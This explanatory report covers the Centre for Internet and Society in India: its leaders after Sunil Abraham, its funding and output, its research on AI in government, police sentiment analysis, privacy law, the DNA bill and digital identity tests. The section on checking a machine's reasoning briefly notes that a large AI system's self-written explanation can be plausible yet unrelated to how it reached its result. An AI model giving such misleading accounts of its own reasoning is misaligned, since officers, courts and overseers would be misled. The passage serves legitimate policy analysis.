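# The Centre for Internet and Society (India) after Sunil Abraham: its leaders, research and halt

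## Who led the Centre for Internet and Society after Sunil Abraham, and what were its priorities?

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is a non-profit research organisation in Bengaluru, India, that studies how the internet and digital technology affect rights, public policy and daily life. Sunil Abraham, an engineer and advocate of open-source software, co-founded it in 2008 and led it for about eleven years. Amber Sinha, a lawyer who had managed several of its research programmes, was executive director from March 2020 to June 2022. Elonnai Hickok, chief operating officer by 2018, led the centre's work on privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity. CIS halted all its programmes on 1 May 2025.

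CIS is legally a society, a form of member-run association under Indian law. Seven people signed its founding memorandum on 4 July 2008, according to the Sunil Abraham Project's *Centre for Internet and Society*, a page on a website about Abraham's career. Abraham signed as president, and the other officers were the researchers Achal Prabhala and Nishant Shah and the lawyer Lawrence Liang. In a concept note that month, CIS criticised existing internet policy groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States, for approaching the subject from American and European perspectives, and proposed an agenda based on Asian conditions.

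The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) described in its *2018–2019 Annual Report* how it tried to influence policy. Its researchers looked for a law or policy that the government was about to settle, published evidence relevant to that decision, and hoped to be invited to join the committee in charge. If they weren't invited, they gave the research to campaigners or took it to the press themselves. CIS generally avoided taking institutional positions, which let its staff work with both activists and companies. It also believed it had created a field in India, because three of its fellows had gone on to found their own research organisations, including the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University, Delhi.

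CIS's approach depended on government invitations, but by 2016 it had "lost much of its cachet with the government", according to Dharmakumar (2016) in *The people who influence India's evolving technology policy*, a profile for the news site The Ken. The article's unnamed sources blamed "antagonistic" submissions to officials, and Dharmakumar added that CIS had leaked official notices about blocked websites. Abraham was still known as a resourceful and agile leader who kept up with policy changes. His successor would take on the strained relationship with the government, but would not necessarily have his reputation.

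### The handover

Sources give different dates for Abraham's departure. The Sunil Abraham Project's page on CIS dates it to mid-2019, while the biography on the same website gives November 2019 as the end of his term. The fullest account is a news report published within a year of the events on the technology policy site MediaNama, *Sunil Abraham Joins Facebook India's Public Policy Team, Headed by Ankhi Das* (Jalan, 2020). It states that Abraham was executive director until November 2019 and then interim executive director until March 2020, when Sinha replaced him.

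On that account there was no vacancy, because Abraham remained in charge even after October 2019, when he joined ArtEZ University of the Arts in Arnhem, the Netherlands, as an endowed professor. The two roles overlapped for about five months, and how he divided his time between them is unknown.

News of Sinha's appointment came on 20 March 2020. Abraham joined Facebook India that October as public policy director for data and emerging technology. According to The News Minute's *Facebook hires Sunil Abraham as public policy director for data and emerging tech*, his duties included representing the company in policy discussions on data protection and privacy, two of the subjects CIS was known for.

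CIS was still working through its change of leadership six months into Sinha's term. In September 2020, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American funder, gave it $60,000 to help with its "leadership transition" and to draw up a five-year plan, according to the foundation's public grant record, *Centre for Internet and Society* (2020). A second Hewlett record shows that the foundation added $115,000 two months later for general running costs over two years. General support isn't tied to a single project, so a new director can decide how to spend it.

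Sinha's term ended in June 2022, according to *Amber Sinha*, a biography on the OECD's AI policy website. By June 2024 the executive director was Tanveer Hasan A K. In *CIS Team*, a staff page, Krishna describes him as a former manager of CIS's Wikimedia work who had since worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity behind Wikipedia. It remains unclear when he took over and who was in charge immediately after Sinha.

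### What Hickok and Sinha did

Hickok was chief operating officer, a title Carnegie Endowment's *Elonnai Hickok* also gives her, and none of the available sources lists her as executive director. She still had a large influence on CIS's research. Privacy Conference 2018's *Elonnai Hickok*, a speaker's biography, credits her with leading the work on privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity, and with writing extensively on digital identity, DNA profiling and intermediary liability (when an internet company is responsible for what its users post). She had studied international development and political science at the University of Toronto.

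Outside CIS, she co-chaired the labour and economy working group of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups that CIS had joined in 2017. She also held an alternate seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative, where companies and campaigners work on free expression and privacy.

In 2018–19, CIS's accounts listed her among its consultants, at ₹337,300 a month. She was the best-paid person at CIS, earning about 41% more than Abraham, who earned ₹238,975. CIS did not explain the difference, and a consultant's fee may have to cover costs that an employer would pay for an employee. It is unclear exactly when she stopped being chief operating officer. CIS's report for 2020–21 lists no publications or talks by her, which suggests that her part in the research had shrunk or ended by then.

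Sinha rose through the same side of the organisation. He had been a corporate lawyer before turning to public policy, and according to his publisher's page, Rupa Publications' *Amber Sinha*, he managed CIS's programmes on privacy, big data, digital identity and artificial intelligence. The 2018–19 report lists him as a senior programme manager on ₹125,000 a month. In March 2019, while Abraham was still director, Sinha advertised for up to three people to join a two-year project on digital identity, in Sinha (2019), *Programme Officer - Digital Identity*. His main projects were therefore already running when he was promoted.

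As director he kept those subjects and added free speech. Tech Policy Press' *Amber Sinha* also lists data governance, the rules on who may collect, use and share data, among the programmes he led until 2022. His book *The Networked Public*, on social media and democracy, came out in 2019, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Amber Sinha*. The same biography lists him on CIS's board and in an alternate seat at the Global Network Initiative, a seat Hickok had held before.

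The executive director's seat on the board followed precedent. In March 2019 CIS had ten members, four of whom formed the board: Abraham, co-founder Pranesh Prakash, the telecom columnist Shyam Ponappa, and T. Vishnu Vardhan, a specialist in access to knowledge. CIS paid three of the four monthly, so the board that supervised the executive director consisted mostly of the director and people who worked with him. The board met twice that year.

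Other senior people gave the research some continuity. According to his *About me*, Prakash was policy director until 2018 and then became a research fellow. Sumandro Chattapadhyay, the research director, led a programme called Researchers at Work. The Reuters Institute's *Sumandro Chattapadhyay* also lists open data, digital identity and digital labour among his duties. Anubha Sinha, a senior programme manager, handled copyright and represented CIS at the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva. By 2020–21, CIS's report listed Chattapadhyay as the "external" reviewer of four Wikimedia studies, so his position at that point is uncertain.

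### Staff and money

The 2018–19 report is a much better guide to CIS as an institution. It lists ten staff, or 36 people including consultants, 25 of them men. CIS also had about 50 interns a year, mostly from law schools. Consultants did much of the research. They included Arindrajit Basu, Ambika Tandon, Aayush Rathi, Shweta Mohandas and Gurshabad Grover, whose names appear often in CIS's later work on AI, labour and censorship, and who were each paid between ₹40,000 and ₹87,000 a month. If everyone on the pay lists had worked the full year, their pay would have totalled about ₹29 million.

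Grants that year totalled ₹26.7 million, or roughly $380,000 at the time. The Wikimedia Foundation was by far the largest donor. Its two grants, worth ₹9.3 million or 35% of the total, funded Access to Knowledge, the programme that supports Wikipedia and related projects in Indian languages. Hewlett gave ₹2.8 million for cybersecurity, the Partnership on AI gave ₹1.4 million, and Facebook India, Abraham's later employer, gave ₹690,000.

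The individual grants add up to only ₹20.2 million, leaving about ₹6.5 million without a named source. Some of that may have come from six funders that are missing from the annual report's table but appear in the 2018–19 donor list on the Centre for Internet and Society's website. They include Google India, the Mozilla Foundation and Azim Premji University. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether these funders account for the gap.

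CIS's website shows that its number of donors grew before Sinha took over, from ten in 2017–18 to 18 the next year and 21 in 2019–20. Most of the 21 were based outside India. CIS could accept foreign money only because it was registered under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010, which controls foreign funding of Indian non-profits.

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), which had campaigned for transparency, disclosed less about itself in Sinha's first full year as director. Its *Annual Report 2020–2021* does not list staff, donors, salaries or spending, and the donor list on its website stops at 2019–20. Apart from the two Hewlett grants, it is therefore impossible to tell from CIS's own publications whether it grew or shrank under Sinha.

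### Where AI and privacy stood

Output is easier to compare, though only roughly. CIS counted blog entries by programme in 2018–19 but published no such count for 2020–21, so the second column below is a tally of every item in that year's report, including events and interviews.

| Programme | Blog entries, 2018–19 | Listed items, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet governance | 59 | 49 |
| Access to Knowledge (with openness in 2020–21) | 29 | 11 |
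| Researchers at Work | 26 | 24 |
| Telecom | 8 | 5 |
| Digital identity | no separate count | 2 |

Internet governance, which covered privacy, free speech, cybersecurity and AI, was the largest programme in both years. Wikimedia work brought in the most money in 2018–19 but produced under a quarter of the blog entries, partly because much of it was training volunteers and running workshops. Telecom work stayed small. Accessibility for disabled people, one of CIS's founding concerns, still appeared in its 2018–19 programme chart but had no chapter in either report, so its decline began before the change of director.

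CIS's public presence fell sharply between 2018–19 and 2020–21. Its 2018–19 report gives the number of news articles quoting CIS as 123 on one page and 125 on another; the 2020–21 figure was around 35. CIS organised 29 events in 2018–19, while its 2020–21 report lists two events and a webinar. The pandemic explains much of the drop in events, but it explains the fall in press coverage less well, because contact-tracing apps, the ban on TikTok and new rules for social media kept CIS's subjects in the news throughout that year. Abraham had been a frequent commentator, so his departure may have reduced CIS's press coverage, although the two reports may also have counted articles differently.

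CIS's internet governance work in 2020–21 was mostly about free speech. Of the 49 items, 34 concerned censorship or the duties of online platforms, nine concerned privacy and cybersecurity, and five came under "Artificial Intelligence and New Age Technologies". Those five had little to do with AI. They were comments on a proposed framework for non-personal data, an interview with a CIS researcher, blog posts about TikTok and the environmental cost of email, and a Twitter chat on the attack on the US Capitol. Two years earlier, CIS was publishing studies of AI in Indian banking and of the government's AI task force.

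The heading doesn't cover all of CIS's work on AI, however. Mohandas and Torsha Sarkar's article on automated content moderation is listed under intermediary liability. Sinha co-wrote guidelines on ethics for researchers using big data, which included a review of ethical codes for AI and are listed under Researchers at Work. CIS's staff had come to deal with AI while studying other subjects, and this was increasingly true of privacy too.

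The clearest case is a study of domestic workers who find jobs through digital platforms. CIS carried it out with members of the Domestic Workers Rights Union, and the union's members did fieldwork themselves instead of serving only as interviewees. Four of them then published essays about the experience:

- Parijatha G.P. wrote about MyGate, an app that manages entry to gated housing estates, and about the surveillance of migrant workers in Bengaluru.
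- Radha Keerthna found that conditions on the platforms resembled those in traditional domestic work, above all in how invisible the labour was.
- Sumathi, a union leader, reflected on being an activist and a researcher at once.
- Zeenathunissa described how hard it was to speak to workers whom employers and companies watched constantly.

The last of these affects both the evidence and the workers' lives. If surveillance keeps people from talking, a survey will tend to miss the most heavily surveilled workers, and union members may reach some of them where an outside researcher would not. Working with a union also has a drawback, since it has its own view of the employers and platforms under study. CIS published the essays as accounts of doing the research, and they contain no estimate of how common any of these experiences were.

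A companion report by Geeta Menon, with support from three domestic workers' unions, followed workers in Bengaluru through the Covid-19 lockdowns. Menon held government bodies and residents' associations responsible for further marginalising them. CIS also published a survey of app-based drivers, for which two transport workers' federations collected 2,128 responses across six cities. It commissioned four field studies of delivery and taxi work in Mumbai and New Delhi. In one of these, Sarah Zia examined how algorithms that assign work and set revenue targets shaped drivers' days and their plans for the future.

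Labour research filled the first five entries in the 2020–21 highlights, but much of it began before Sinha took over. On 19 July 2019, when Abraham was still in charge by most accounts, the four field researchers met in Bengaluru to compare early findings. The federations ran their survey between July and November that year. The 2018–19 programme chart already included "future of work" as a branch of internet governance, and Hickok was then co-chairing the Partnership on AI's group on the same subject.

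Other parts of the later report are even older. Both years' highlights include CIS's response to the government's December 2018 draft rules for internet companies. The 2020–21 introduction to the telecom programme gives the number of broadband subscriptions in India as about eight million, a figure that was many years out of date by then.

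## What did its research on artificial intelligence find and recommend?

CIS published its main studies of AI in 2018, when Abraham was still director. It found that the government was keen on AI but had put little of it to use, and urged officials to address fairness, privacy and accountability before using it more widely. Sinha later worked on the narrower problem of how a police officer or a judge can check a machine's conclusion before acting on it.

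### The 2018 study of AI in government

CIS started with case studies of AI in Indian health care, banking, manufacturing and government, and asked outsiders to comment on early results. At a roundtable in New Delhi on 16 March 2018, Sinha presented the findings so far to an audience from universities, law, finance, civil society and government, according to CIS's report of the event. A month later, *AI in Governance* appeared on CIS's website, posted from Hickok's account. She probably did not write it, because a later CIS report credits what seems to be the same document to S. Goudarzi and N. Khaniejo.

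That later report, *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*, is the fullest of CIS's studies of AI in government. Basu and Hickok wrote it, Sinha was one of its three editors, and it was released as a working draft in September 2018. It covered policing, education, defence, the courts and routine government work such as sorting documents. For the courts, it drew on the example of the United States, where judges already used software to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend.

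They counted a system as AI only if it could learn and help to make decisions. They classed a tool that repeated the same task or decision as automation. In their words, "the AI system replaces the brain whereas automation replaces the muscles". This distinction is hard to apply in practice, since software that ranks neighbourhoods by crime risk both learns from data and repeatedly makes the same kind of decision.

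Their main finding was that AI in Indian government was mostly still "on the horizon". Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka were ahead of other states, especially in education and agriculture. Private companies were building most of the technology, usually under contract or in partnership with the government. Much of what Indian officials were discussing was already in use in the United States, Britain or China. Basu and Hickok saw this as an advantage because India could study what had gone wrong elsewhere before buying the same systems.

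Plans had gone furthest in policing. Delhi Police was working with the Indian Space Research Organisation on a system that combined calls to the police helpline with satellite images and grouped incidents into "hotspots", so that commanders could send officers there. The police updated the crime map every 15 days. In Rajasthan, the police had hired a start-up, Staqu, to pilot an app that used machine learning to register and track suspects and search for missing people. The national crime database that such tools could draw on was meant to link about 15,000 police stations by 2012, but the government did not finish setting it up until August 2017.

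Basu and Hickok based this survey on press releases, media briefings and newspaper articles, and said they hoped to add first-hand information later. It is therefore better evidence of what officials had announced than of what the police were using. For example, it repeats a forecast that predictive policing would reach five states by March 2018 without establishing whether this had happened, although CIS published the report six months after that date.

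The recommendations were mostly about the state's duties to citizens. Basu and Hickok wanted agencies to assess an algorithm's likely effects, check its use against constitutional principles, and give people a way to seek redress. They also wanted AI to assist officials instead of replacing them, and thought each area of government needed its own rules. Some proposals were closer to industrial policy, such as renegotiating India's trade commitments to help domestic AI companies.

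### A policy agenda for India

Nine days before that report, CIS published *AI in India* (Sinha, Hickok and Basu, 2018), a broader set of proposals drawn from all the case studies. It compared India's plans with other countries' national strategies and made recommendations on data, education, funding and law. Both of the people who later led CIS in this period co-wrote it, so it is the best single statement of their shared position on AI.

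The research found that India's public datasets were patchy, so start-ups often built prototypes with American or European data and then had to retrain their systems for Indian users. The mismatch matters most in areas such as health, employment and finance. Sinha and colleagues asked central and state governments to publish more data, and suggested ways for companies to let researchers work with private data without handing it over. They also wanted the national data marketplace proposed by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to be limited to private data so that it would not replace open government data.

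Health start-ups described a different obstacle, the demand from doctors and hospitals for evidence from clinical trials. They said trials were expensive and so slow that a product could be obsolete by the time it won approval. Sinha and colleagues agreed that conventional trials were a poor fit for digital health products. They were open to the start-ups' suggestion of running trials jointly with doctors, provided this did not weaken the testing. The start-ups have an interest in lighter requirements, so their account is best read alongside the doctors' reasons for caution.

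In the agenda, Sinha and colleagues argued that fundamental rights in the Indian constitution bind the state whenever it performs a public function, even if it uses software bought from a company. They concluded that the government should bear primary responsibility for any AI it uses to deliver services. They proposed standard contracts that would oblige developers to be transparent, with continuing checks by the government and outside experts. Agencies would also have to assess a system's effect on human rights and fair procedure before deploying it.

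The agenda also covered discrimination by private companies. A lender might turn people down because of where they live, which can stand in for caste or religion even when the lender's software uses neither. Sinha and colleagues therefore called for rules on "disparate impact", where a practice harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. They also asked for a comprehensive privacy law.

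However, they did not want a new AI rule for every industry. They advised the government to find the gaps first and amend existing rules where possible, noting that banking, health and investment already had many regulations that could apply to AI. They left some questions open, such as whether a chatbot must disclose that it is one and whether a facial recognition camera needs a warning sign.

Abraham shared much of this outlook. In the same year he, Hickok, Sinha and six colleagues responded to NITI Aayog's national strategy in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*. They called the strategy a welcome step but questioned its criticism of Indian patent law as unattractive to AI developers. They saw no historical evidence that AI needed patents to develop, and warned that widespread patenting could shut out smaller companies.

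### Abraham's 2019 draft

In September 2019, near the end of his time as director, Abraham published a more prescriptive brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, under his own name. He argued that the rules should depend on who is using AI, whom it affects and which rights are at stake. He thought that general ethical principles, or one law for all AI, would regulate some uses too lightly and others too heavily. He offered the brief as a "straw man framework" to provoke more detailed discussion, and left out military uses because he lacked expertise in them.

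| Use of AI | Role for people | Access to code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised mass surveillance by the state | Banned | Banned |
| Other law enforcement | A person must approve each action | Internal audits |
| Welfare and other public services | A person can override the system | Public, under open licences |
| Private companies in areas covered by discrimination law | A person can override the system | Companies may keep both secret |

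The ban covered facial recognition in centralised state systems. Abraham argued that it was unrealistic to give powerful technology to the police and intelligence agencies and then expect them to obey strict rules about it. The ban is his boldest departure from the 2018 agenda, which suggested stricter regulation for some police uses and a review of surveillance law. His reasoning also raises doubts about the next row of the table, where he preferred internal audits of other AI systems because he thought that opening police code and data to outsiders would endanger national security and invite misuse. If agencies can't be trusted to follow rules on facial recognition, it is not obvious why their internal audits would be reliable.

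For welfare, Abraham wanted much more openness. He thought a person who lost a benefit should be able to ask for an explanation, demand that a human step in, and hold a named official responsible. Governments had adopted free-software policies in the 2000s, but these became ineffective when suppliers stopped selling copies of programs and began running them as online services. To fix this, he proposed requiring the GNU Affero General Public License, which obliges anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network to share the modified code.

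Private companies would face lighter demands. They would assess privacy risks and certify their own compliance, and a regulator would investigate if it strongly suspected discrimination. They would not have to publish their code or training data, or meet the standards of repeatability and explanation that Abraham set for the police, because he regarded trade secrets as necessary for competition. Discrimination could be hard to detect under this system, because a rejected borrower sees only one decision and a regulator may have little reason to suspect a pattern until someone has compared many. The 2018 agenda went further and included regular audits whose results would be at least partly public.

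Companies with a stake in such rules helped to pay for the work. The launch poster, Abraham's *AI* (2019), lists Google and Facebook as supporters, and Abraham joined Facebook a year later. Neither fact shows that the funding shaped his conclusions, and his draft would have banned mass surveillance systems, which would have cost technology companies some government business. But the trade-secret exemption favours companies like these, so their support is relevant when judging it.

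### How police software scores a post

Abraham's draft also mentioned an idea from Sinha's research on sentiment analysis, software that infers attitudes from text. Indian police had been interested in such software for years. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *social media monitoring*, Mumbai's police opened a "Social Media Lab" in 2013 to follow Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, with an app that could analyse sentiment and identify influential users. The paper also cites press reports of software that would count the negative posts in a writer's history and judge whether the writer was trying to cause trouble.

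Sinha examined whether such a tool's conclusions could stand up to legal scrutiny. His manuscript, *Use of Sentiment Analysis by Law Enforcement*, dates from 2019, before he became director. CIS posted a mathematical appendix to the work from his account in May 2020, two months after his promotion. The Centre for Internet and Society's *technical appendix* describes a "supervised" method, in which software learns from examples that people have already labelled. In outline, such a tool works like this:

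1. People label a collection of documents as positive or negative.
2. The software extracts features from each document, such as words or phrases.
3. It counts how many positive and how many negative documents contain each feature.
4. It sorts the features into groups according to their polarity, meaning how positive or negative they are.
5. When a new post arrives, it looks for those features and combines their polarities into a score.

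A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the training data has 100 positive and 100 negative posts. "Proud" appears in 30 of the positive posts and 10 of the negative ones, while "burn" appears in 5 positive and 45 negative. A simple way to score a word is to subtract its negative count from its positive count and divide by the sum of the two. "Proud" then gets (30 − 10) / 40 = +0.5, and "burn" gets (5 − 45) / 50 = −0.8.

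If someone writes, "Proud of my mother's curries, even when they burn," and the tool averages the scores for "proud" and "burn", the post scores −0.15. A system that flags everything below zero would flag it. The arithmetic is correct, but the tool treats "burn" as negative, perhaps because many of the negative posts it learned from were about riots. It can't distinguish those posts from one about cooking.

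A judge who saw only the figure −0.15 could not discover the mistake. To rely on the score, a court would need to know which posts the software was trained on, who labelled them and what the labellers meant by "negative". It would also need to know how the tool combined the words and why the police chose zero as the threshold. Finally, it would need a reason to think the score was relevant to the case, because anger at a government is negative in tone but is not evidence of a crime.

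Abraham's draft splits the technical part of this test in two. A system is replicable if it always gives the same answer to the same question, and scrutable if a person can explain how it works. The tool in the curry example would be replicable, since it would return −0.15 every time, but repeating the calculation wouldn't show that its premise was wrong.

### Checking a machine's reasoning afterwards

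Sinha's answer to this problem was what Abraham called the "retrospective adequation of machine inferences to human reasoning". "Adequation" means bringing one thing into line with another. On Abraham's account, the software would produce a readable explanation along with its decision, so that a person could think the matter through and review the result. A human must be able to find adequate reasons for the machine's conclusion after it is reached, but the machine need not reason as a human does.

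In the example, the explanation might be that the tool flagged the post mainly because of the word "burn". An officer who read the whole sentence would discard the result at once. If the post had described a plan to burn down a shop, the same explanation would point to something worth investigating, but the officer's reason to act would come from reading the post, not from its score.

The strongest objection is that an explanation can be convincing without being true. A tool that counts words is easy to explain, because anyone can look up the counts. Large neural networks spread their calculations over billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. If such a system writes its own explanation, the text may be plausible but have little to do with how the system reached its result. An officer who trusts that explanation could be worse off than one who has only a score, because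 a score without an explanation is easier to doubt.

Sinha had already partly replied in the 2018 agenda, where he, Hickok and Basu argued that explaining a decision is different from making a system completely transparent. A developer does not have to trace every calculation, but must be able to show how particular factors affected the outcome. They cited two methods from the researchers Doshi-Velez and Kortz, one to find which inputs had the greatest effect on the outcome and the other to find which factors would have changed it. Removing "burn" from the made-up post, for example, raises its score from −0.15 to +0.5. That test works on complex systems as well as simple ones and does not depend on a system's description of itself.

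This reply has merit, but it can't show a court whether a factor *should* have counted. It may also fail when a system responds to combinations of many words, so that no single change alters the result. The agenda quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's view that giving reasons is essential to legal judgment. If he is right, a police force that can't supply usable reasons for a score should not ask a court to rely on it, however accurate the software is on average.

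Disclosure also has risks. People who know which words trigger a police system can avoid them, and training data may contain private messages. Sinha, Hickok and Basu proposed different levels of transparency for different audiences, depending on the possible harm and the sensitivity of the data. For instance, an oversight body might see more than the public. This would protect some secrets, but a defendant would still need enough information to challenge the evidence.

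The agenda also presented a proposal by Oswald and colleagues that would let courts judge an algorithm while it was still experimental. The public body would get the benefit of the doubt at first, but would have to return for another hearing within a set time. This might suit a system that schedules hospital appointments, but it is riskier for police software because anyone it wrongly flagged during the trial period would be harmed.

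### Lessons from administrative law

Sinha returned to the subject in February 2024, after leaving CIS, in three essays for the Mozilla Foundation. They start from the premise that governments were delegating decisions long before they had algorithms. A legislature passes a law, a ministry writes rules under it, and an official applies them to individual cases. Sinha argued that administrative law, which governs that chain, offers lessons for the transparency of AI, according to Mozilla's summaries on *Amber Sinha*. The second essay uses the history of administrative decisions to work out how much transparency people should expect when the state uses an algorithm.

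The comparison is useful because it moves the question away from the inside of the machine. Courts can ask what rule an official applied and which facts mattered without inspecting the official's brain. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an official can answer new questions about a decision under cross-examination, while courts examining software usually have only the records and tests that its designers planned for.

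Sinha devoted the third essay to the bigger problem that private companies pose for the approach. Rules for the public sector do not cover most of the algorithmic decisions that people encounter, including those in finance, insurance, private health care and entertainment. A bank does not exercise state power, so it does not automatically owe its customers reasons for its decisions, as a ministry would owe a citizen. Sinha asked how transparent companies should be, a question that Abraham's draft had largely resolved in favour of trade secrets.

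### What colleagues wrote

CIS's other researchers continued to comment on government AI policy while Sinha was director. In July 2020, NITI Aayog published a working document on responsible AI. *Comments on the Working Document*, by Mohandas, Basu and Tandon, welcomed it as a significant statement of intent and singled out its acknowledgement that responsible AI must fulfil constitutional responsibilities through workable principles. Basu, Hickok and Sinha had made much the same case two years earlier. The government had since moved towards CIS's position, at least on paper, though this does not establish that CIS caused the change.

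In early 2025, while the government was still developing its AI guidelines, Mohandas, Amrita Sengupta and Anubha Sinha submitted CIS's comments on an official report about them. Neither Hickok nor Amber Sinha was running CIS by then, and AI had changed a great deal since the 2018 reports, which were mostly about systems that sorted, predicted or recognised things. Those reports came out four years before ChatGPT, which could write a passable essay in seconds.

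Aparna Bhatnagar and Sengupta took up that change in an essay on generative AI in higher education, which the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Governance Blog* lists under March 2025. They saw potential benefits in personalised learning and research, but worried that students would hand over too much of their thinking to software and absorb the biases in its training data. They applied theories of education and knowledge to the policies of universities and governments. This approach suits their question about what students should be able to trust, but only a study of students could measure whether AI weakens critical thinking. CIS halted its programmes about six weeks after the essay appeared.

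## What did it argue about privacy, digital identity and data protection?

CIS wanted Indian law to give people more control over their data, and to make the state justify taking data without their consent. Hickok applied this idea to DNA databases, and Sinha to national identity systems and welfare. Both drew on nine privacy principles, including consent and openness, that a government committee led by Justice A.P. Shah had set out in 2012. Parliament did not pass a data protection act until 2023, after Sinha had left CIS.

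### Updating the privacy principles

On 24 August 2017, India's Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that privacy is a fundamental right. Prakash and Hickok (2017) explained in *Right to privacy not just for privileged few* that courts could now strike down laws for violating that right. About two weeks later, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) published proposals for a data protection law. Its website lists them under Hickok's account, but Sinha wrote them, and Hickok and Vipul Kharbanda edited them.

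Sinha, in *Rethinking National Privacy Principles*, argued that the Shah principles relied too much on people reading a notice and agreeing to it. Notices were long and vague, and refusing often meant giving up an essential service. Even a careful reader could not predict what a company might learn by combining many harmless details. Sinha's main proposals were:

- Anyone who received personal data from a third party would have to tell the person concerned.
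- Consent would require a clear action, and each new purpose would require fresh consent.
- A company could not refuse service to someone who withheld data that the service didn't need.
- People could get a copy of their data, including data a company had gathered by observing them, and take it to a competitor.
- People would learn that the police had obtained their data, unless telling them would endanger security or an investigation.
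- Companies would regularly assess how their use of data affected privacy and discrimination.

He also suggested technical aids, such as letting people withdraw consent with a single text message.

Two exceptions weakened the plan. A company could use data for a purpose the person had not agreed to if it showed a "legitimate interest" that outweighed the person's own. People's right to a copy of their data also excluded anything a company had inferred about them. A borrower could therefore see her payment records but not the risk category a lender had put her in, which might matter more. Sinha partly made up for this with a separate right to ask what kind of algorithm a company used and what it had done to reduce bias.

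### The DNA bill

Hickok's privacy work included a long campaign over DNA profiling. CIS sat on an expert committee that the government formed in 2013 to settle the text of a DNA bill, and formally dissented from the committee's conclusions. In July 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, published a new draft of the bill. It provided for national and regional data banks with DNA profiles from crime scenes, offenders, suspects, missing people and the unidentified dead.

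In a comparison for the Centre for Internet and Society, Hickok welcomed several changes from the 2015 draft. Under the new draft, the police would need consent to take a sample from someone under arrest, unless the offence carried the death penalty or more than seven years in prison. If the person refused, a magistrate could still order it. The new draft also dropped a plan to use the profiles for population statistics and included rules for destroying samples and deleting some profiles, but it did not provide for the automatic removal of innocent people's profiles.

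She objected mainly to how much the bill left open. It permitted DNA testing in matters unrelated to crime, including immigration and "establishment of individual identity", and left privacy and security safeguards to later regulations. In *Here's why we need a lot more discussion* (Hindustan Times, 2017), she called for people to have the right to know that the data bank held their DNA, to see their records and to challenge the storage. She also wanted a general privacy law, since a DNA law alone could not fully protect people.

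Hickok also asked for a study of false matches that accounted for India's large population and large families. Searching more profiles produces more false matches. For example, if a damaged crime-scene sample had a one-in-a-million chance of matching any given unrelated person, a search of five million profiles would produce about five false matches on average. Large families would raise the number because relatives share more DNA than strangers.

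Mohandas and Hickok (2019) judged in *The DNA Bill has a sequence of problems* that the bill's next version still failed to deal adequately with privacy and security. PRS Legislative Research, which analyses bills for Indian legislators, found that a later version still allowed testing to establish "individual identity".

The government withdrew the bill on 24 July 2023, according to the Lok Sabha (2023), the lower house of Parliament. The minister in charge said a 2022 law on identifying suspects and convicts already covered most of its clauses, as Rising Kashmir's *DNA Technology Bill withdrawn from Lok Sabha* reported. Udayavani's *Govt withdrew DNA Bill as it didn’t want elaborate safeguards* reported that Jairam Ramesh, an opposition politician who chaired the parliamentary committee on the bill, accused the government of withdrawing it to avoid the safeguards his committee had recommended.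 Ramesh had a political interest in that explanation, but either way the withdrawal ended the bill to which Hickok had wanted to add safeguards.

### Aadhaar and the Governing ID tests

India already had a much larger biometric database, Aadhaar, which links a national identity number to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. Enrolment is officially voluntary, but taxpayers need a number, and it is often the only identification that providers of essential services accept, according to Research ICT Africa's *Testing, 1-2-3* (2021). In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down most private use of Aadhaar, partly because companies might exploit the data or use it to profile people. The government then changed the law to let companies use Aadhaar with the holder's consent.

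CIS began its international study of digital identity systems in May 2019, with partners in Brazil and Kenya and a grant from Omidyar Network India. In *Design and Uses of Digital Identities*, Sinha and Saxena (2019) asked which uses of an ID are appropriate and how its designers should approach the technology. CIS had presented draft principles in June at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, and published them on its website in August as "The Appropriate Use of Digital Identity".

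In *Governing ID*, the final version of which appeared on 2 March 2020, Bhandari, Trikanad and Sinha concluded that judging a use of an ID also requires judging the system's design and the rules around it. They proposed 15 tests in three groups, covering the rule of law, rights and risks.

On the same day, CIS published an application of the tests to Kenya's population database, Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number"). According to Nyakundi, in *Huduma Namba*, the Kenyan government had set it up to improve services, root out fake IDs and fight the militant group Al-Shabaab. In *Kenya's Huduma Namba Programme*, Sinha split some of the tests and left out others, which gave him 19 questions. The table groups his findings under the original 15 tests.

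| Test | Question | Finding on Huduma Namba |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule of law** | | |
| Legislative mandate | Does a clear and valid law authorise the system? | Failed: the government put it in an 86-page act that amended over fifty laws |
| Legitimate aim | Does the law have a legitimate aim that covers every purpose? | Passed: better public services and simpler registration |
| Actors and purposes | Does the law specify who may use the ID and why? | Partly: it covered government agencies, but not companies, and was vague about the data |
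| Redress | Can people find out about misuse, correct errors and get a remedy? | Inadequate: some rights on paper, but no working regulator |
| Accountability | Is there independent oversight? | Failed: no independent regulator |
| Mission creep | Do legislators or courts control new uses? | Failed: unclear purposes and no procedure for adding more |
| **Rights** | | |
| Necessity and proportionality | Is the loss of privacy necessary, and proportionate to the aim? | No separate verdict |
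| Data minimisation | Are there limits on collecting, using and keeping data? | Failed: no clear limits |
| Access control | Who can see the records that the ID's use creates? | Unclear for agencies, no rules for companies |
| Exclusion | Can people still get services if the ID fails or they lack one? | A continuing concern: no clear alternatives |
| Mandatory use | If the ID is compulsory, are there valid legal grounds? | No separate verdict |
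| **Risks** | | |
| Risk assessment | Do officials assess possible harms before approving uses? | Failed: no clear consideration of risk |
| Differentiated approach | Are the rules stricter for more harmful uses? | No separate verdict |
| Proportionate regulation | Do the rules reflect how likely and how severe the harm is? | No separate verdict |
| Response to risks | Can the authorities restrict or ban high-risk uses? | Failed: no plan for breaches, and a data protection law not yet in operation |

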